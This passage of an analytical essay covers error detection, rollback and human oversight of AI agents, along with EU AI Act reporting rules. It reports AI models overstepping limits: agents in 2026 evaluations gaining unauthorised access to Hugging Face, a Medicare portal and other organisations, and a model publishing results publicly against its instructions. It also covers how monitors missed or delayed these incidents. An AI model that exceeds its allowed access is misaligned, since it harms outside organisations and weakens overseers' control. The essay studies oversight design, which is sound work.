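Missed errors are worse, because the harness saves them and every later rollback restores them. Suppose the check is as good as the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that Dubey measured, which detected 54.8% of faults and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. Without checks, a run of 25 steps with r = 0.04 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. With a check every 5 steps, 40% of finished runs would still contain an error. Checking after every step costs far more and would lower this only to 39%, assuming the judge detects the same share of errors in one step as in five. Raising detection to 90% while still checking every 5 steps would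 help much more, lowering the share to 11%.

Supercomputer operators often run quick, partial checks between saves and a check that catches every error just before each save. Benoit and colleagues score a partial check that detects a share d of errors as d/(2 − d), divided by the time the check takes. By this measure, a check that detects 80% of errors in a tenth of the time scores 6.7 times as high as a perfect check. But their design still relies on the perfect check, and most AI pipelines don't have one. A supercomputer can repeat a calculation and compare the results, whereas two attempts by an agent may differ without either being wrong, or may both reflect the same misunderstanding.

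### Saves that already contain the error

Rollback works only if some saved state is older than the error. Suppose the harness in the website run had saved the agent's state every 5 steps. When git printed its message at step 23, the saves from steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 would all have put the agent back in the wrong directory. Only the state from before the run began would have been clean.

One solution is to keep several saves. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, estimate how many a system needs. If the time from error to detection follows an exponential distribution with a mean of D steps, and the system keeps the last k saves, taken T steps apart, then the chance that all of them contain the error is at most

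e^(−(k − 1)T/D)

With a mean delay of 10 steps and a save every 5 steps, this limit is 37% for three saves and 5% for seven. Rollback also requires identifying which save is clean, which means working out when the error began. Judges that read finished traces often get this wrong.

Aupy and colleagues prefer to check the state just before saving it. If the check is perfect, the latest save is always clean and the system never needs an older one. With a fallible judge, it seems wise to check before saving and also keep older saves.

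### What a restart repeats

Restoring a clean save may not help if the agent makes the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and they expect a restored agent to repeat it. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agent shared with others.

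The figure of 56 may be too high. Language models are partly random, so an agent that returns to just before a bad plan may write a better one. When Shen and colleagues restarted failing programming runs partway through, the new attempts succeeded about twice as often as continuing would have. Restarting doesn't fix a garbled task description, because the description comes from outside the agent.

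Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. Several controls could qualify in the same run, but only one could be the most direct.

| Control | Would have reached the error (of 95 runs) | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
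| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules enforced during the run | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Separating trusted from untrusted information | 4 | 1 |
| Saving and restoring state | 1 | 0 |

This table counts a control only if it detected the error. Restoring a saved copy could have saved 35 runs, but rollback only repairs errors and doesn't detect them, so the last row is consistent with that figure. Rollback needs a separate check to trigger it.

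These numbers are a language model's judgements, not the results of trials. The figure of 70 runs for the judge is probably the most optimistic, because the annotator had hindsight. The table is more useful for deciding which controls to test than for predicting how many failures each would prevent.

### Telling the agent what went wrong

Dubey tested a repair on live agents that collected figures with tools and reported a total. Ordinary software recomputed the total from the tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required call. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with new model calls. Dubey repeated this three times for each of 55 failed runs, with different hints.

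| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered | p-value against no hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 16% | – |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% | 0.035 |
| The check's finding, with figures | 36% | 0.019 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| A policy that adapted the hint | 21% | 0.61 |

Luck accounts for the 16% recovery rate, and naming the failed check raised the rate to 45%. This was the only hint whose advantage remained significant after Dubey corrected for testing five hints. More detail didn't seem to help. Hints with figures recovered 36% of failures, even though 26 of the 55 contained the correct total. But the gap between 45% and 36% is only about five runs, so it may be chance.

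Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and took roughly one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any. The counts match the set of runs that Dubey had inspected when he wrote the checks. If they are the same runs, the results overstate how well the checks work. But on 120 new runs, the checks still caught 93% of failures without a false alarm. The more serious limitation is that software can check this task by recomputing sums, and it can't judge whether a plan makes sense that way.

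In a smaller test with 25 runs and five kinds of planted fault, a retry reliably fixed only goal drift, where agents recovered in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, the retry returned the same broken result. The monitor was still useful when agents got stuck in loops, because it stopped those runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Actions that a rollback can't undo

A saved state covers only what the harness controls. If the agent has sent an email, returning the agent to an earlier step removes its record of the email, but the recipient still has it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore pairs each action that changes an outside system with a *compensating action* that would reverse its effect. This could mean refunding a payment or, for the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", changing the name back. Some actions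 can't be reversed. For example, a correction sent after a mistaken email doesn't make the recipient forget the first one. Compensation also gets harder when several agents work at once, since another agent may already have acted on the change.

Rollback can even make things worse, because an agent that no longer has a record of a payment may pay again. Conventional software prevents this with an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that this protection can fail with agents, because the model writes the request from scratch each time. If the harness derives the key from the wording, "invoice 118, €400" and "€400 for invoice no. 118" get different keys, and both payments go through. A key based on the invoice number alone would prevent this, as would a list of completed payments that the rollback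 does not change.

Few systems seem to handle these cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The interval formula doesn't cover these cases either, because it measures an error by the number of steps that must be repeated. A payment to the wrong account may do far more harm than repeating any number of steps, so the harness should check just before it sends the payment, even if the last scheduled check was one step earlier.

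## What late detection does to human oversight

When an error gets past the automatic checks, a person usually has to deal with it, and a later alarm makes that harder. Suppose an agent takes six actions a minute and the alarm sounds 20 minutes after the error. The agent has then taken 120 actions that nobody has reviewed. If 1% of its actions are irreversible, the chance that those 120 include at least one irreversible action is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

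The reviewer then has to find the error. Reading the 120 actions at ten seconds each takes another 20 minutes. If the agent keeps working, it takes 120 more actions in that time and the reviewer never catches up, so it makes sense to pause the agent before reading. Real traces can be far longer. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dubach, who analysed the company's report on his personal website, says its daily totals add up to 17,613 actions. At ten seconds each, one person would need 49 hours to read them.

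Before anyone detects a faulty output, other people may build on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published a result on a public site, although its instructions allowed it to post only to the company's internal chat. OpenAI soon withdrew the result, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. The method was good, so this did no obvious harm, but a wrong figure could have spread in the same way.

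A late alarm can also lead people to blame the wrong step. Suppose a personnel officer approves a holiday using the outdated leave policy, and payroll notices months later. The approval is the easiest step to blame because it has a person's name on it, but the error began when the retriever returned the wrong document. If the company only tells its officers to be more careful, the retriever will keep returning the outdated policy.

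### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A *blocking review* holds an action until a person or a model approves it. A *later review* lets the action go ahead and examines it afterwards. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve an action, the choices in the example look like this:

| Arrangement | Actions taken without review | Irreversible ones among them | Time for 120 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
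| Review after 20 minutes | 120 | 1.2 | 20 minutes |
| Approval of every action | 0 | 0 | 80 minutes |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | About 119 | 0 | About 21 minutes |

The last arrangement is the most attractive, but it depends on the harness detecting every irreversible action. If the harness misses one in ten, an irreversible action will go through unreviewed about every three hours.

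Whether an action justifies a blocking check depends on how much worse the harm gets if nobody catches the error until later. A blocking check is worthwhile if

p × d × (L_late − L_early) > c

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L_late and L_early are the losses with and without the delay, and c is the cost of the review and the wait. Take a payment with a 2% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who notices 80% of errors, and an extra loss of €5,000 if the money has already gone. The check is worth €80, far more than a review that costs €3. For an edit to a draft, where the delay adds perhaps €10 of rework, the same check is worth 16 cents. A wrong conclusion in an unpublished report may be serious, but if a reviewer can correct it just as easily tomorrow, it doesn't need a blocking check.

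By this test, the best candidates are payments, messages to outsiders, publication, deletions without a backup and changes to access rights. Actions that do no direct harm, such as switching off logging or deleting saved states, also belong on the list because they make every later error harder to find and repair.

A model can do some of the oversight. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permissions before they run, and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that, in preliminary tests, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. It is hard to know how usable such a strict check would be without knowing how many harmless actions it would also flag.

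The July post on long-horizon models describes another weakness of approving actions one at a time. Each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole trace as it grows. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The pause holds back the next action but doesn't prevent the ones that led to the alarm.

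OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the post gives no figures and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

### What frequent alarms do to reviewers

At six actions a minute, an agent takes 360 actions an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, the reviewer gets about 18 false alarms an hour. If one action in 200 is wrong and the monitor catches 80% of those, the reviewer also gets about 1.4 true alarms an hour, so only about one alarm in 13 is real. At two minutes per alarm, one agent's alarms take up 39 minutes of every hour, and a reviewer with two agents can't keep up. A busy reviewer will be tempted to dismiss alarms without reading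 them, since that would be the right decision about 12 times out of 13.

Google's Bigtable engineers received so many alerts that they missed the few that mattered. A case from Australia in 2026 suggests that noisy channels can also delay a warning from outside. In September, OpenAI emailed the agency Services Australia to report that one of OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare statistics. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which was prone to hoaxes and which staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that the email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September and that staff first dealt with it at 2:12 pm the next day. That delay of 35½ hours is longer than a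 daily check should allow.

These are anecdotes, and the delay in Australia may have had more to do with staffing than with hoaxes, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. Developers of monitors evidently take the problem seriously. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often.

### How three incidents came to light

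The Medicare case is one of three incidents in 2026 in which models being tested gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The companies' accounts and press reports give fairly exact dates.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Developer discovers its role | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
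| What first revealed it | Hugging Face's own detection | A search of old runs | A search of old runs |
| Developer informs those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems and cut off access on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged activity in the company's own infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The companies found the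 connection by comparing the symptom Hugging Face had seen with the traces OpenAI held.

OpenAI had received earlier alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research environment. Staff on call investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Another alert on 5 July led to repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other warnings as ones the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is true, a faster alarm would not have been enough by itself, because staff had an alert two weeks before the breach.

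OpenAI has since changed its rules so that reviewers should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. Together, these limits allow up to an hour before a pause, during which an agent working at six actions a minute could take 360 more actions. The new rule is still a clear improvement on letting the work continue while people investigate, though it makes each false alarm more disruptive.

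Outside investigators also examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period begins after both earlier alerts, so the investigation could not properly examine why people had not stopped the activity sooner.

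OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

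OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a similar review after the Hugging Face case. In Australian time, 83 days passed between the access and the email. Tom's Hardware counts 84 because it combines a US date with an Australian one. Nobody seems to have known about the access for the first 54 days. The other 29 passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident internally, a delay the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. The prime minister made the incident public on 24 September, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that it should have handled its response better.

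In the three cases, no live monitor led the developer to stop the activity before it affected somebody else. But an error that a monitor catches in time rarely makes the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often monitors succeed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough in the three incidents, where the developers found the problem within four months. But Article 12 doesn't require anyone to read the logs while the system is running.

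Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, override its output and stop it. The article sets no limit on how long an error may go unnoticed, and stopping an agent does not undo the 120 actions it has already taken.

Article 14 does require a blocking review for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Users of these systems may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for some police and border uses. A blocking check makes sense here because nobody can fully undo a wrongful arrest.

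These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 73, on serious incidents, is in a separate chapter that was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

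### When the reporting clock starts

Article 73 requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest deadline is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. This limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

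A provider therefore can't wait until it fully understands the cause. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The Act allows the first report to be incomplete.

It is less clear when a provider becomes "aware". The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, so a company that knows about the harm but not its system's role may not yet be aware of a serious incident. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach by 17 July and found evidence of its own models' involvement on 20 July. A fifteen-day period would end on 1 August if counted from the first date and on 4 August if counted from the second. The difference would be much larger if a provider took months to discover its system's role.

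In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Article 73 would not have covered either case, because these were internal tests and not high-risk systems on the European market. A separate duty in Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But this kind of rule has a gap, because the 54 days before anyone noticed would not have counted. A company that takes two months to detect an incident has as long to report it as one that takes an hour. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after selling them, which makes it harder to avoid looking for incidents, but it sets no maximum detection delay.

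Voluntary rules can be slower still. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. The Medicare case was not among them. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, with a first notice "as soon as possible".

Article 73 also limits how a provider can repair the damage. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A rollback that overwrites the faulty state could do that, so the harness should save a copy of that state before it restores an earlier one.
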